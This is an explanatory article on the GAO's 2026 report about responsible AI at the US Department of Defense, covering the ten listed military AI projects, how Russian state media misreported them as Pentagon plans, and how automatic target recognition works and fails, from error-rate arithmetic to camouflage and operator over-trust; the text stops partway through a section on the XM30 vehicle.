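# The Ten US Military AI Projects in the Government Accountability Office's 2026 Report

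## What is the document, and which ten projects does it list?

On October 14, 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits government departments for Congress, published a report on how the Department of Defense (DOD) governs its use of artificial intelligence. Its subject is "Responsible AI", the DOD's own approach to making AI systems safe, lawful and trusted by their users. To learn how far that approach had reached actual projects, the auditors questioned ten parts of the department about one AI project each, and an appendix describes the ten. They include drone-spotting sensors for an infantry fighting vehicle, software that recognizes targets from uncrewed naval craft, and a system of AI agents for cyber operations. (An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that plans and carries out several steps toward a goal.)

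Six weeks later, on November 26, the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti and Sputnik, a service of the same state media group, presented the listed projects as things the Pentagon plans to do. The Pentagon is the DOD's headquarters and the everyday name for the department, which the administration also calls the Department of War. GAO, not the Pentagon, compiled the list as a set of examples while reviewing the department.

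### Who wrote the report, and for whom

GAO is part of the legislative branch. It examines how federal departments spend money and carry out policy, reports to Congress, and recommends changes that it has no power to impose. *Artificial Intelligence: Actions and Opportunities to Implement Responsible Use in DOD* cites a provision in Senate Report 118-188 as the reason for the review. The Senate Armed Services Committee attached that Senate report to its defense authorization bill for fiscal year 2025. Committees often use such reports to give GAO assignments, and in this one the committee requested a review of how DOD implements and oversees its guidance on responsible AI.

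The audit ran from September 2024 to October 2026 and produced a 24-page report in question-and-answer form, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), an article on a small AI news site. In January 2026, after the auditors had finished surveying the ten projects, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a new AI strategy, which GAO described as emphasizing "a wartime footing" and calling for an "AI first" force.

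The DOD's components, GAO's term for the military services, defense agencies and commands, develop and run most of their own AI. Above them is the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer, or CDAO, an abbreviation used for both the officer and the office. The Deputy Secretary of Defense created the post in December 2021, and its holder is the Secretary's principal adviser on data and AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. The office succeeded the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which the department closed in 2022. It reported to the deputy secretary until August 2025, when it moved one level down, under the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering. In autumn 2026 the department rebranded it as the Super Intelligence Office, but GAO's report uses the older name.

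For responsible AI, the CDAO writes the guidance and policy, and the components carry them out in their own projects, with their own money and staff. An auditor checking whether the guidance has any effect therefore has to ask the components.

GAO asked about use cases. The report defines a "use case" as "a specific scenario where AI is employed", so a use case need not correspond to a single weapon, product or contract. GAO's example is Maven, a DOD project dating from 2017 that automatically detects and identifies objects in images and video so that analysts can look first at whatever seems unusual. In that passage, GAO does not identify Maven as one of the ten projects.

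### How the auditors put the list together

Bot Mutiny names the ten components. Five are military services: the Army, the Navy, the Air Force, the Space Force and the Marine Corps. Three are agencies. The Defense Intelligence Agency studies foreign militaries, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency turns satellite and aerial images into maps and intelligence, and the Defense Threat Reduction Agency works against nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The other two, Special Operations Command and Cyber Command, draw their people from several services.

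Each component answered the survey for one use case. The survey ran from June 12 to August 14, 2025, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), and the project summaries reflect information current through March 2026. So when the report came out, the survey answers were more than a year old and the project summaries were about seven months old.

NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes the survey's respondents as ten officials involved in building the ten systems. They knew details an outsider would struggle to get, but they were also reporting on their own projects. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that some of the projects were at an early stage. That could affect the answers to GAO's questions about compliance with the DOD's principles, since a team still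 building a prototype may not yet have decided how to monitor the finished system.

### The ten projects

GAO summarizes the projects in appendix I of its report. The table is based on press accounts of those summaries, chiefly RIA Novosti's *Пентагон хочет внедрить ИИ в бронетехнику и морские дроны* (2026) ("The Pentagon wants to introduce AI into armored vehicles and naval drones"). Sputnik's Chinese version of the story, *五角大楼希望将人工智能引入到装甲装备和海上无人艇当中* (2026), has nearly the same headline but differs on some points. "Unknown" in the table means that these accounts don't give the information.

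| Component | Purpose of the project | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Army | Find and track enemy drones in real time, with AI sensors on the future XM30 infantry fighting vehicle | In development |
| Navy | Recognize targets automatically from uncrewed naval craft | In development in Sputnik's account; RIA Novosti has the Navy already introducing it |
| Air Force | Unknown | Unknown |
| Space Force | Pick out possible threats in orbit, including weapons disguised as debris | Unclear: "introducing" in RIA Novosti, "using" in Sputnik |
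| Marine Corps | Help battalions and smaller units make decisions, through a network of AI agents, when they have no contact with higher command | In development (testing) |
| Defense Intelligence Agency | Unknown; possibly the search for military objects in satellite images and video | Unknown; the image search is in use |
| National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency | Unknown; possibly the search for military objects in satellite images and video | Unknown; the image search is in use |
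| Defense Threat Reduction Agency | Unknown | Unknown |
| Special Operations Command | Let air and sea drones from different makers operate together, through software named CHAOS | In development |
| Cyber Command | Bring data from many sources into one interface built on a large language model, with AI agents, for cyber operations | In development, with Johns Hopkins University |

The two intelligence rows share an entry because RIA Novosti attributes the image search only to "intelligence structures", which could mean both agencies or only one. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency is the more likely owner, but this is a guess based on its main work, which is imagery.

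*The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026), an NPR story in the version a local station carried, includes an illustration from GAO's report. The caption mentions three projects, for "counter-camouflage" and target recognition, but does not name the component behind the counter-camouflage project. That project may be the Space Force's, which RIA Novosti describes as telling disguised weapons from ordinary space debris, but it could just as easily be one that RIA Novosti left out. The caption also calls the projects "weapons", which is imprecise because most of those in the table are sensors or software that find, sort or coordinate things. Whether any of them would then select and attack a target is a separate question with its own rules.

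The stage column is also somewhat uncertain, because it rests largely on the verbs in short news stories, and two newsrooms of one media group used different verbs for the Navy and the Space Force. Sputnik reports that GAO noted some of the systems are still in development, which agrees with what Czyz told NPR. The Russian account describes only the image search as already in use.

### How an audit became a story about Pentagon plans

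The report was a check on oversight, and American coverage in October treated it that way. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) led with vacant posts in the office that oversees responsible AI. NPR's story two days later was about projects that did not closely follow the department's guidelines, and the ten projects were background in both stories.

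RIA Novosti's story, published at 1:55 a.m. Moscow time on November 26, opens by stating that the Pentagon plans to introduce AI into armored vehicles, naval drones and other combat systems to recognize targets faster and conduct autonomous operations. It correctly credits GAO's report and mentions that the ten projects are illustrative, but it omits the report's subject, responsible AI, and the auditors' findings. A three-point summary at the top of the page, which RIA Novosti labels as the work of its own AI, also leaves out GAO and covers only the Pentagon's plans.

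The story lost more context as other outlets retold it. RIA Novosti had written that the report considers ten illustrative projects. Later that morning, the summary line of the Russian newspaper Argumenty i Fakty's *Пентагон намерен внедрить ИИ в бронетехнику и морские беспилотники* (2026) used the same Russian verb but made the American military its subject. This turned an auditor's examination of existing work into the military weighing its options. APA's *Pentagon plans to integrate artificial intelligence into armored vehicles and naval drones* (2026), a later English version from Azerbaijan, opened by saying that the department planned to integrate AI into "combat platforms" and cited GAO as the authority for this.

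"Plans" is accurate for at least one entry, since the Army intends to put the sensors on the XM30, a vehicle it is still developing. But GAO was not announcing a decision, and the projects were not new in November 2026. Each existed in some form by the summer of 2025, when officials answered questions about it. The word is wrong for the image search, which intelligence agencies already use, according to RIA Novosti itself.

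RIA Novosti wrote that automatic target recognition, software that finds objects in sensor data and labels each one by type, had become the "main priority" for the military. An hour later, Kolinichenko (2026), in *Пентагон намерен внедрить ИИ в бронетехнику и морские дроны*, repeated the claim for the state outlet Vesti in a way that suggests the report itself had named the priority. GAO wrote that the use cases it examined "included automatic target recognition and agentic AI, among others", without ranking them. The term "priority areas" in the same part of the report refers to the six principles for responsible AI that the deputy secretary set out in 2021.

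RIA Novosti quotes no passage to support its ranking, so we can only guess at the basis, but it may have counted projects. Four of the seven projects it describes, those of the Army, the Navy, the Space Force and the intelligence agencies, involve finding or identifying military objects. CHAOS would be a fifth under Sputnik's description, which mentions target recognition as well as coordination. But that count depends entirely on which single project represented each component. If the Army had answered for a different project, the count could have changed without any change in the Army's priorities.

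Some older evidence supports RIA Novosti's reading. In December 2023 DefenseScoop, a trade news site, quoted an earlier GAO report according to which the DOD's AI work for warfighting largely focused on recognizing targets through intelligence and surveillance analysis, giving recommendations to operators on the battlefield, and making uncrewed systems more autonomous. Target recognition is thus a large and long-standing area of work for the department, so its frequent appearance among the ten projects is unsurprising. But that passage covers only AI for warfighting and doesn't rank the three areas. Calling target recognition the military's main priority goes further than GAO did in either passage.

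Sputnik's Chinese version, published about half an hour after RIA Novosti's, drops the claim about priority but adds an error of its own. Sputnik writes that the Marine Corps uses AI to make tactical decisions without orders from above, whereas RIA Novosti wrote that the agents help units make decisions when they have no link to their command. A battalion that has lost its radio link has to act on its own judgment with or without software, and a program that advises its officers leaves the decision with them. Sputnik's sentence can easily give the impression that the program has replaced the chain of command.

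### Why ten cases cannot stand for the department

CDAO officials told GAO that the DOD had reported 378 AI use cases as of February 2026. Ten is less than 3 percent of that number. National polls can describe a whole country from a far smaller share because they sample people at random and include many more than ten. Even if GAO had picked ten projects at random and found some trait in four of them, the usual 95 percent confidence interval for the true share would run from about 12 to about 74 percent, which is too wide to be of much use.

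The survey took one project from each of ten chosen components rather than a random sample, so a service with many AI projects counts as much as an agency with a handful. GAO described the survey as "nongeneralizable", as Bot Mutiny notes, and cautioned that the sample cannot show how widely its findings apply across the department. Such a survey can still identify problems and show what they look like from inside a project. If an official reports that nobody has decided how to monitor a system after deployment, that describes only one system, but it is a reason to ask whether others have the same problem.

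The sample also looks lopsided in its subject matter. The projects that press accounts describe all concern combat, intelligence, cyber operations or monitoring space. None involves predicting when equipment will need maintenance or matching personnel to jobs by skill, which the Congressional Research Service also counts as military uses of AI. A reader who took the list as representative would think that the DOD uses AI for little besides finding and fighting enemies.

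Even the larger number, 378, is probably too low. According to EconoTimes, CDAO officials said that it came from the data available to them and that they were seeking more information. Other federal agencies have to submit inventories of their AI use cases, but the DOD is exempt, as GAO noted in a separate review of generative AI across the government. In March 2022, GAO recommended that the department improve its process for compiling an AI inventory. Without a complete inventory, auditors can't draw a random sample from all of the department's AI projects.

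The list is not a budget or a procurement plan either. GAO has no say in what the armed forces buy. Its two recommendations to the Secretary of Defense concern a charter for a council that coordinates work on responsible AI and the staffing of the office behind it, and the press accounts of the ten projects include no sums, quantities or delivery dates. For another review, which did study AI purchases, GAO examined 13 acquisitions in depth at four agencies, including the DOD, to see how they bought the technology and what difficulties they met. Whether the XM30 gets its drone-spotting sensors will depend on the Army's program, its contracts and the money Congress appropriates for them.

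## How does automatic target recognition work, and how does it fail?

The drone-spotting sensors for the XM30, the software for uncrewed naval craft and the search of satellite images all depend on automatic target recognition. Lincoln Laboratory, a defense research center at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed a complete system for radar images in 1993 (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition*, 2025). The system first discarded the parts of an image that clearly held no target, then separated real targets from natural clutter in what remained, and finally identified each target. Neural networks now do most of this work, but the order of the steps has changed little.

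### From the sensor to a decision

Suppose a drone is searching farmland for tanks. The type of sensor it carries determines what data the software has to work with. A camera gives fine detail but needs light and clear air. An infrared sensor records heat, so a running engine stands out at night. Synthetic aperture radar, or SAR, sends out radio pulses from a moving aircraft or satellite and combines the echoes into an image. It works in darkness and through cloud, but its images look little like photographs. They are grainy, and a small change in the viewing angle can move the bright points that make up a vehicle. Under water, where light and radio waves fade quickly, sonar uses sound to form an image.

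The data then go to a neural network, a program with millions of adjustable numbers. During training, developers show it labeled examples, and an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers until the outputs match the labels. In use, the network marks regions of the image that may contain an object and gives each region a score for every class it knows, such as 0.91 for "tank" and 0.06 for "truck". The system reports the highest score as its confidence. A score of 0.91 can be read as a 91 percent chance of being right only if someone has checked the scores against real outcomes, and only in conditions like those of the check.

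The software reports only those candidates that meet a threshold score. If the developers set the threshold at 0.8, the software reports the object scored 0.91 and drops one scored 0.7. A tracker then links reports over time. It predicts where each object should be in the next image, matches new reports to those predictions, and drops an object that fails to reappear. The output is a list of objects with positions, labels and paths, which a person or a weapon acts on.

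Engineers distinguish three levels of knowledge about an object. Detection establishes that something is there, such as a vehicle at the edge of a wood. Classification puts it in a category, such as tank or truck. Identification determines the exact model or the side it belongs to. Usage varies, and Zhou and colleagues count everything after detection as classification, including telling a Boeing 737 from an Airbus A330. The distinction matters when deciding whether to shoot. Russia and Ukraine both use the T-72 tank, so software that correctly identifies the model still has not determined which side the tank belongs to.

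Recognition is called "aided" when a person confirms the software's report and "automatic" when no one does. The same network can be used for either. The US Army tried aided recognition in a November 2025 exercise for its new command-and-control system, according to Breaking Defense's *‘That’s a tank’* (2025). Maj. Gen. Patrick Ellis, who commands the 4th Infantry Division, said, "Now it identifies that as a tank, which generates the fire mission" (a task for artillery). ExecutiveGov, a news site for government contractors, reported that Ellis said the AI performed well on single targets and that later tests would involve several at once. Lafontaine (2025) wrote in *C5ISR Center research connects aided target recognition with small UAS* that Army researchers also want to put aided recognition on small drones so that a squad can spot targets faster.

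### Why a good detector can be wrong most of the time

Two measures describe how well such a system does. Recall is the share of real targets that it finds, and precision is the share of its reports that are right:

recall = correct reports ÷ (correct reports + missed targets)

precision = correct reports ÷ (correct reports + false reports)

A third number, the false-alarm rate, is the share of harmless objects that the software reports as targets. People easily confuse it with the share of reports that are false, which can be very different.

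Say the drone's sensor picks up 20 tanks and 9,980 harmless objects, such as tractors, sheds and rocks. If the software has a recall of 95 percent, it finds 19 of the 20 tanks. If its false-alarm rate is 1 percent, it also reports about 100 of the harmless objects as tanks. Its precision is therefore 19 ÷ (19 + 100), or about 16 percent, which means about five out of six reports are wrong.

The cause is the rarity of tanks. If *p* is the share of objects that are real targets, *r* the recall and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

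precision = *rp* ÷ (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

With *p* at 0.2 percent, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.19 percent for half of the reports to be right. In a test collection with equal numbers of tanks and other objects, the software from the farmland example would reach a precision of 99 percent. A developer could quote that figure honestly, but a commander could learn almost nothing from it about a search of open country. *Anomaly-Aware YOLO* (2025) therefore stresses the importance of testing infrared detectors on scenes without any target. Accuracy, the share of all objects that the software sorts correctly, is no better guide. It is 99 percent in the farmland example, but a program that never reported anything would score 99.8 percent.

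Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses. Suppose a stricter setting cuts recall to 80 percent and the false-alarm rate to 0.1 percent. Precision rises to about 62 percent, but the software now misses four tanks instead of one. Which setting is better depends on how much harm a miss or a false alarm would do, which the software cannot determine. "Constant false-alarm rate" detectors, which date from radar's early decades, are designed to keep the false-alarm rate steady by adjusting the threshold to the clutter around each point.

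Unfamiliar conditions can lower recall and raise the false-alarm rate at the same time. If recall drops to 80 percent and the false-alarm rate rises to 3 percent, the software finds 16 tanks and raises about 299 false alarms, so precision falls to about 5 percent. Most of that drop comes from the higher false-alarm rate, since precision would have been about 14 percent if only recall had fallen.

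### When a second look helps

A drone can look at an object again, and its tracker can be set to report only objects detected twice. A harmless object has a 1 percent chance of being mistaken for a target on each look. If the errors in the two looks are independent, the chance of both mistakes is one in 10,000, so only about one of the 9,980 harmless objects is still reported. Recall then falls to 90 percent (0.95 × 0.95), while precision rises to about 95 percent.

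But a rock that looks like a tank will still look like one a second later. If every false alarm recurs, the second look removes none of them. If half of them have a lasting cause and half are due to chance, about 50 remain.

| Case | Tanks reported, of 20 | False reports | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One look, familiar conditions | 19 | 100 | 16% |
| One look, unfamiliar conditions | 16 | 299 | 5% |
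| Two looks, independent errors | 18 | 1 | 95% |
| Two looks, half of the false alarms recur | 18 | 50 | 26% |
| Two looks, all errors recur | 19 | 100 | 16% |

Errors often share a cause. *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (2026) points out that distance, poor image quality and objects in the way make it harder both to identify an object and to locate it, so the two kinds of error tend to occur together. Fog or a low sun will also affect successive images in much the same way.

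*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, warns that treating related measurements as independent makes the combined estimate look more certain than it is. *Correlation-Aware Evidential Fusion for Trusted Multi-View Classification* (2026) reports an experiment with artificial data that added near-copies of one view to a system combining several views. The copies raised confidence without adding information. They also outweighed a different, useful view, and accuracy on the class that needed it dropped by as much as 4.26 percent. A method that discounts repeated evidence kept the changes in accuracy and confidence within about 1.2 percent, though it can't supply missing information.

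A second check for decoys has to use a different kind of sensor from the first. A plywood tank may look real on camera from every side, but it has no warm engine, so an infrared sensor has a fair chance of exposing it.

### Scenes and angles outside the training data

The 3 percent false-alarm rate above is assumed for the arithmetic. Tests in new conditions have found larger losses, and a radar study from November 2026 also identified part of the cause.

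For more than 25 years researchers have compared their methods on MSTAR, a public set of radar images of ten military vehicles that the US Air Force and the Pentagon's research agency DARPA released in the 1990s. Networks now classify about 99 percent of its test images correctly. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, blacked out the center of every image, which removed the vehicle and left only a thin frame of ground. A network trained on what remained still identified the vehicle correctly 73.3 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing. Each vehicle's images shared something in the background that the network could use instead. Researchers had known about this weakness since 2004–2005.

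Shaya then turned to *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), a much larger Chinese collection that its makers built because MSTAR's conditions were too tidy. It covers 40 civilian vehicle models in five kinds of terrain. Shaya trained a standard image network on two simple scenes, sandstone and bare soil, and tested it on a factory site, a city and woodland. Accuracy was 96.8 percent on held-out images from the training scenes and 22.8 percent in the new ones. With the vehicles removed from the images, the network scored 75.6 percent on the old scenes and 6.9 percent on the new. It had learned to identify vehicles partly by the ground around them, which caused errors on new ground.

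Showing the network only the vehicle raised accuracy in the new scenes by 8 points, to 30.8 percent, but the network still misnamed more than two in three vehicles. A network that other researchers had already trained on about 180,000 radar images did no better, with 16.8 percent on full images and 26.1 percent on the vehicle alone. All of these figures are for naming a vehicle in a small image cut out around it. A fielded system would first have to find the vehicle and would make further errors finding it.

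The viewing angle also affects accuracy. Shaya trained networks on radar images taken at some downward angles and tested them on images taken at others, keeping the number of training images the same. Average accuracy was 57 percent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39 percent at 30 degrees and 26 percent at 45. Spreading the same number of images over more angles did not help.

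Shaya also tested incomplete libraries, with more worrying results. A military's reference collection will often cover most vehicles from a given angle but lack a few, so Shaya withheld ten of the 40 vehicles at the test angle. At a gap of 45 degrees, the network recognized the missing vehicles only 9.0 percent of the time, compared with 22.4 percent when it had seen no vehicles at all from that angle. It misidentified 89.5 percent of their images as vehicles that the library did cover. It did fairly well on the covered vehicles, so a user would have had little reason to suspect a problem. Because the radar's angle is always known, Shaya proposes a simple safeguard in which the system compares that angle with the library's entries for each candidate vehicle and passes the image to an analyst when the gap is large. This could catch some wrong answers before anyone acted on them, although Shaya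 has not tested how many, and it would not make the network any better at recognizing the vehicles.

Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025), researchers from the US Navy, the Air Force and a contractor, tested a way for software to detect that an image is unfamiliar. In *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, they trained networks on simulated radar images and tested them on real images of the same ten vehicles. Without further measures, accuracy on the real images ranged from 11 to 26 percent, hardly better than guessing for some networks. Adding heavy random noise to the simulated images during training raised accuracy to between 73 and 92 percent, presumably because the noise kept the networks from relying on fine details that the simulation got wrong. But the researchers had tuned the noise on real images, so a team with only simulations might not do as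 well.

Their alarm measured how far each image lay from the training examples in the network's internal representation. It flagged every photograph of a household object and every image of pure noise, but it was a poor guide to accuracy. In the four networks they examined closely, it flagged between 48 and 92 percent of the clean simulated images, which the networks classified well, but only 16 to 32 percent of the real images, on which accuracy was lower. An operator who switched the system off whenever the alarm sounded would lose many correct answers and still accept many wrong ones.

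Infrared detectors show the same sensitivity. *Rethinking Evaluation of Infrared Small Target Detection* (2025) lists one detector's scores on four datasets, on a scale from 0 to 1 that measures how well the reported pixels overlap the true target. The detector scored 0.608, 0.543, 0.291 and, on satellite images of tiny ships, 0.001.

### Too few pictures of the right vehicles

More varied training data is the obvious way to prepare the software for unfamiliar conditions, but armed forces have trouble getting it. Images of an opponent's newest vehicles are rare, and many of them are secret. For the exercise in November 2025, the Army spent a week training its models on what Ellis called "hulks", old vehicles on the range that soldiers use as targets. This was a sensible start, but the software learned from wrecks on a single piece of ground, the kind of training that let Shaya's networks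 rely on the background. Success on the range is therefore weak evidence that the software can recognize a moving tank in a town.

*Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain* (Fokkinga, van Woerden and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a shortage of training photographs harms detection and how far artificial images can make up for it. The researchers, at TNO, a Dutch research organization that works for the country's defense ministry, trained a detector on either 8 or 24 photographs of each of 15 types of military vehicle. They then added pictures from an image-generating AI, from a conventional 3D simulation, or from both. They tested on 449 real photographs and scored the results by mean average precision, which averages precision over different levels of recall and then over the vehicle types, and runs from 0 to 100. A detection counts as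 correct if it names the right type and its box overlaps the true position well enough.

| Training images | Score with 8 photographs per type | Score with 24 photographs per type |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 62.9 | 83.1 |
| Photographs and AI-generated images | 70.9 | 85.9 |
| Photographs and 3D simulation | 77.8 | 87.9 |
| All three, with AI images drawn over outlines from the 3D models | 82.7 | 89.3 |

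Training on simulated images alone, with no photographs, scored 26.6, so artificial images were useful mainly as a supplement to photographs. Adding sixteen more photographs of each vehicle gave a score of 83.1, about the same as the 82.7 from adding all the artificial images. For an army that can obtain those photographs, adding them is probably cheaper. For one that can't, 150 generated images per vehicle type recovered 8 points without any 3D model. However, most of the pictures were close-up views from the web, and the test pictures came from the same collection as the training pictures. The gains may be different for a distant vehicle half hidden by trees.

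### Camouflage, decoys and deliberate deception

An opponent can also deliberately make conditions differ from the training data, and the oldest way to do this is camouflage.

In another TNO study, *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026), Stein, Eker and colleagues measured the effect of camouflage. They trained a detector on 360 photographs of uncamouflaged vehicles and tested it on 303 photographs of camouflaged ones. The score, a stricter version of mean average precision, fell from 86.6 to 56.8. Branches and leaves lowered the score the most, to 54.1, followed by netting, at 60.4. Multi-spectral camouflage, which is designed to work against several kinds of sensor, lowered it only to 75.4, since it leaves the vehicle's outline largely intact. It might be more effective against an infrared sensor than in these photographs. The vehicles were generally still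 in plain view, so the detector's main difficulty was telling one type from another.

As a remedy, Stein and colleagues had an image-editing AI paint camouflage onto the training photographs. Replacing a quarter of the training mix with these pictures raised the score on camouflaged vehicles to 69.9, recovering somewhat less than half of the loss, without lowering the score on uncamouflaged ones. Much of that gain depended little on realistic camouflage. Laying black bars across the training photographs instead brought the score to 62.6, apparently because the detector learned to recognize partly hidden vehicles. The method also depends on how well the editing AI can depict each type of camouflage. Its first images of multi-spectral camouflage lowered the detector's score to 70.9. After the researchers adjusted the editing AI with 14 pairs of images, the score rose to 76.5, and to 79.8 with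 a larger share of edited pictures, though results on the other types of camouflage then got worse.

Camouflage lowers recall by hiding real targets, whereas decoys add false reports, often with high confidence. Repeated looks with the same camera don't correct this error, because an inflatable tank will pass for a tank in every image. Unless the developers have trained the network on decoys or given it some way to reject unknown objects, it will assign a decoy the nearest label it has, much as Shaya's network did with vehicles missing from its library.

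Other deceptions target the network itself. Researchers have found that small, calculated changes to an image, called adversarial perturbations, can make a network give a wrong answer even when a person would see nothing odd. This works because the network relies on whatever patterns separated the classes in training, and many of those have nothing to do with the features that define a tank. Someone who learns which patterns the network relies on can add or remove them. This is harder on a battlefield than in a computer file, because the altered pattern has to keep working as distance, angle and light change. For radar, Zhou and colleagues also list jamming and other electronic countermeasures as threats, and they count resistance to all of these among the field's unsolved problems.

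A human reviewer offers some protection against such tricks, because a pattern that exploits one network's quirks won't necessarily fool a person. Good camouflage netting, however, may fool both the network and the reviewer.

### Operators who trust the machine too much

Aided recognition relies on a human reviewer, and people are not always good at the job. Some follow an automated system further than its accuracy warrants, which psychologists call automation bias. Others reject sound advice because it comes from a machine, which is called algorithm aversion. *The Psychology of Learning from Machines* (2026) recounts the underlying problem that Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983, which is that automation turns skilled operators into passive monitors, and people monitor poorly.

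Evidence from military settings is scarce, so an experiment at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers, carries some weight. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) asked 236 cadets to decide whether aircraft were friendly or enemy by comparing the shapes of wings and tails. Each cadet had seven or ten seconds to answer, then received advice said to come from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change the answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 university-educated civilians aged 25 or under who had done the same task in 2022.

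In the easier rounds, where the picture showed everything needed for a correct answer, cadets switched to a wrong answer on an algorithm's advice in 3.9 percent of trials and civilians in 9.0 percent. Those percentages include trials in which the algorithm was right. Kahn and colleagues estimate that when the advice was wrong, the rates were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for civilians, after adjusting for differences such as age and skill. Cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when told that the adviser had undergone extensive testing, but this made almost no difference to civilians.

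Training could plausibly explain the cadets' better results, but the experiment can't establish that, because people weren't randomly assigned to West Point and the two groups took part three years apart. In practice rounds, the cadets were right 77 percent of the time and the civilians 52 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing between two answers. The statistical model adjusts for practice scores, but such adjustments are never perfect.

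The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice from the algorithm in about 44 to 45 percent of trials. But the cadets' total of 516 trials is almost exactly the expected number of easier rounds with algorithmic advice, since 236 cadets had five easier rounds each and an algorithm advised them in about 44 percent of those. The count of "rejections" therefore seems to include cadets who already had the right answer and kept it, so it doesn't measure how often they overruled good advice.

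Other research suggests that the setting matters. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) includes nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine hired online workers who had no stake or expertise in the task. The evidence of bias was much weaker among experts doing realistic work. Well-trained soldiers may therefore do better than the alarming laboratory results suggest, although none of these experiments reproduces fatigue or fear.

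How operators behave also depends on the system's error rates. At a precision of 16 percent, only about one in six reports is a real tank, so a reviewer may well stop checking carefully. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) reviews earlier experiments in which false alarms often damaged people's trust and performance more than misses did, although the difference seems to vanish when the errors are easy to see. Operators can also trust a very accurate system too much. A 2016 review that Kahn and colleagues cite found more automation bias when the machine was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied, presumably because the operators had come to expect it to be right. The people who check the software's reports therefore still need training even when the software improves.

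The farmland example gives a rough idea of how much a reviewer could improve precision. Suppose the reviewer approves 18 of the 19 correct reports and about 8 percent of the 100 false ones, the cadets' estimated rate for wrong advice. Precision then rises from 16 to about 69 percent. At the civilians' rate of about 18 percent, precision would still rise to 50 percent.

These figures are probably too hopeful, because they depend on the reviewer having a clear picture. The person often looks at the same blurred image that the software misidentified, so both are likely to make some of the same mistakes. Kahn and colleagues also had everyone commit to an answer before the advice appeared, whereas a soldier using aided recognition would normally see the label "tank" before the object. Asking for the soldier's own judgment before revealing the label, or showing an image from a different sensor,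 would make the human check more independent but would add a few seconds.

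## What will AI do in Army vehicles and in Navy and special operations drones?

Three of the ten projects involve combat vehicles and drones: the Army's drone-spotting sensors for the XM30, the Navy's target recognition for uncrewed craft, and Special Operations Command's (SOCOM) drone-coordination software, CHAOS. GAO's summaries stop at March 2026, so the best clues about later progress come from related vehicle, vessel and software programs.

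### Spotting drones from an XM30

RIA Novosti reports that the sensors search for enemy drones and track them in real time so that soldiers can respond quickly. The AI would therefore receive data about the vehicle's surroundings and show soldiers the position and path of each suspected drone, probably as an alert on a screen. Neither RIA Novosti nor Sputnik names the type of sensor or its maker.

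Many attack drones are only about 30 centimeters across, so a person with healthy eyesight can barely see one from 1 kilometer away and must be much closer to tell it from a bird. A crew inside an armored vehicle has a harder time detecting drones than someone standing in the open, because cameras and periscopes may not cover the whole sky and the engine drowns out the sound of the rotors.

An attack drone flying at 100 kilometers an hour, a plausible speed, covers 1 kilometer in 36 seconds and 200 meters in about 7. Before it arrives, the crew has to look in the right direction, judge whether the object is hostile, and then shoot, jam its radio link, release smoke or drive behind cover. If this takes 15 seconds, they need the alert while the drone is still more than 400 meters away.

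Cameras have a similar limit. Six cameras that each cover 60 degrees can take in the full horizon. If each image is 4,000 pixels wide, the drone is about one pixel wide at 1 kilometer and about five at 250 meters. A lens that covers only 6 degrees would make the drone ten times as wide in the image, but would take in only a sixtieth of the horizon. Designers can use wide cameras to detect movement and a narrow one for a closer look. But movement is a poor clue to the most dangerous drones, because a drone flying straight at a parked vehicle stays at almost the same point in the image and grows only from one pixel to two between 1 kilometer and 500 meters.

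Other sensors avoid some of these problems but have their own.

| Sensor | What it picks up | Main weaknesses on a vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Shape and movement | Darkness, fog, dust, and trees or buildings behind the drone |
| Infrared sensor | Heat from motors and battery | A small electric drone gives off little heat |
| Radar | Echoes of radio pulses | The echo can be as weak as a bird's, and the pulses can reveal the vehicle's position |
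| Radio receiver | Signals between drone and pilot | Some drones send none, because they fly by themselves or a pilot steers them through an optical fiber |
| Microphone | Rotor noise | Short range, and noise from the vehicle's own engine |

Combining several kinds of sensors makes it less likely that a single cause will fool the whole system. A bird may produce a radar echo like a drone's, but it doesn't exchange radio signals with a pilot. If the receiver detects no signals, however, the object could still be a drone controlled through an optical fiber.

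A crew also can't tell from an alert whose drone it is, since both sides may fly the same model, just as both may use the T-72 tank. To identify enemy drones, the system would need more information, such as the reported positions of friendly drones. A crew that fired at every alert could easily shoot down its own side's aircraft.

In RIA Novosti's account, the soldiers handle the response, and Sputnik mentions only detection and tracking, so neither Russian account describes the AI firing a weapon. Automatic fire would not be a large technical step, though, because aiming a gun requires the same continuous tracking. If the Army connected the sensors to a weapon that could select and fire at drones by itself, the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons would apply.

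### A vehicle whose software is running late

The two companies competing to build the XM30 are General Dynamics Land Systems and American Rheinmetall, the US subsidiary of a German arms maker. General Dynamics has entered a vehicle named Wolf, and Rheinmetall has entered a variant of the German-designed Lynx, as Trevithick (2026) reported in *This Is Our First Look At The Wolf Armored Fighting Vehicle*.

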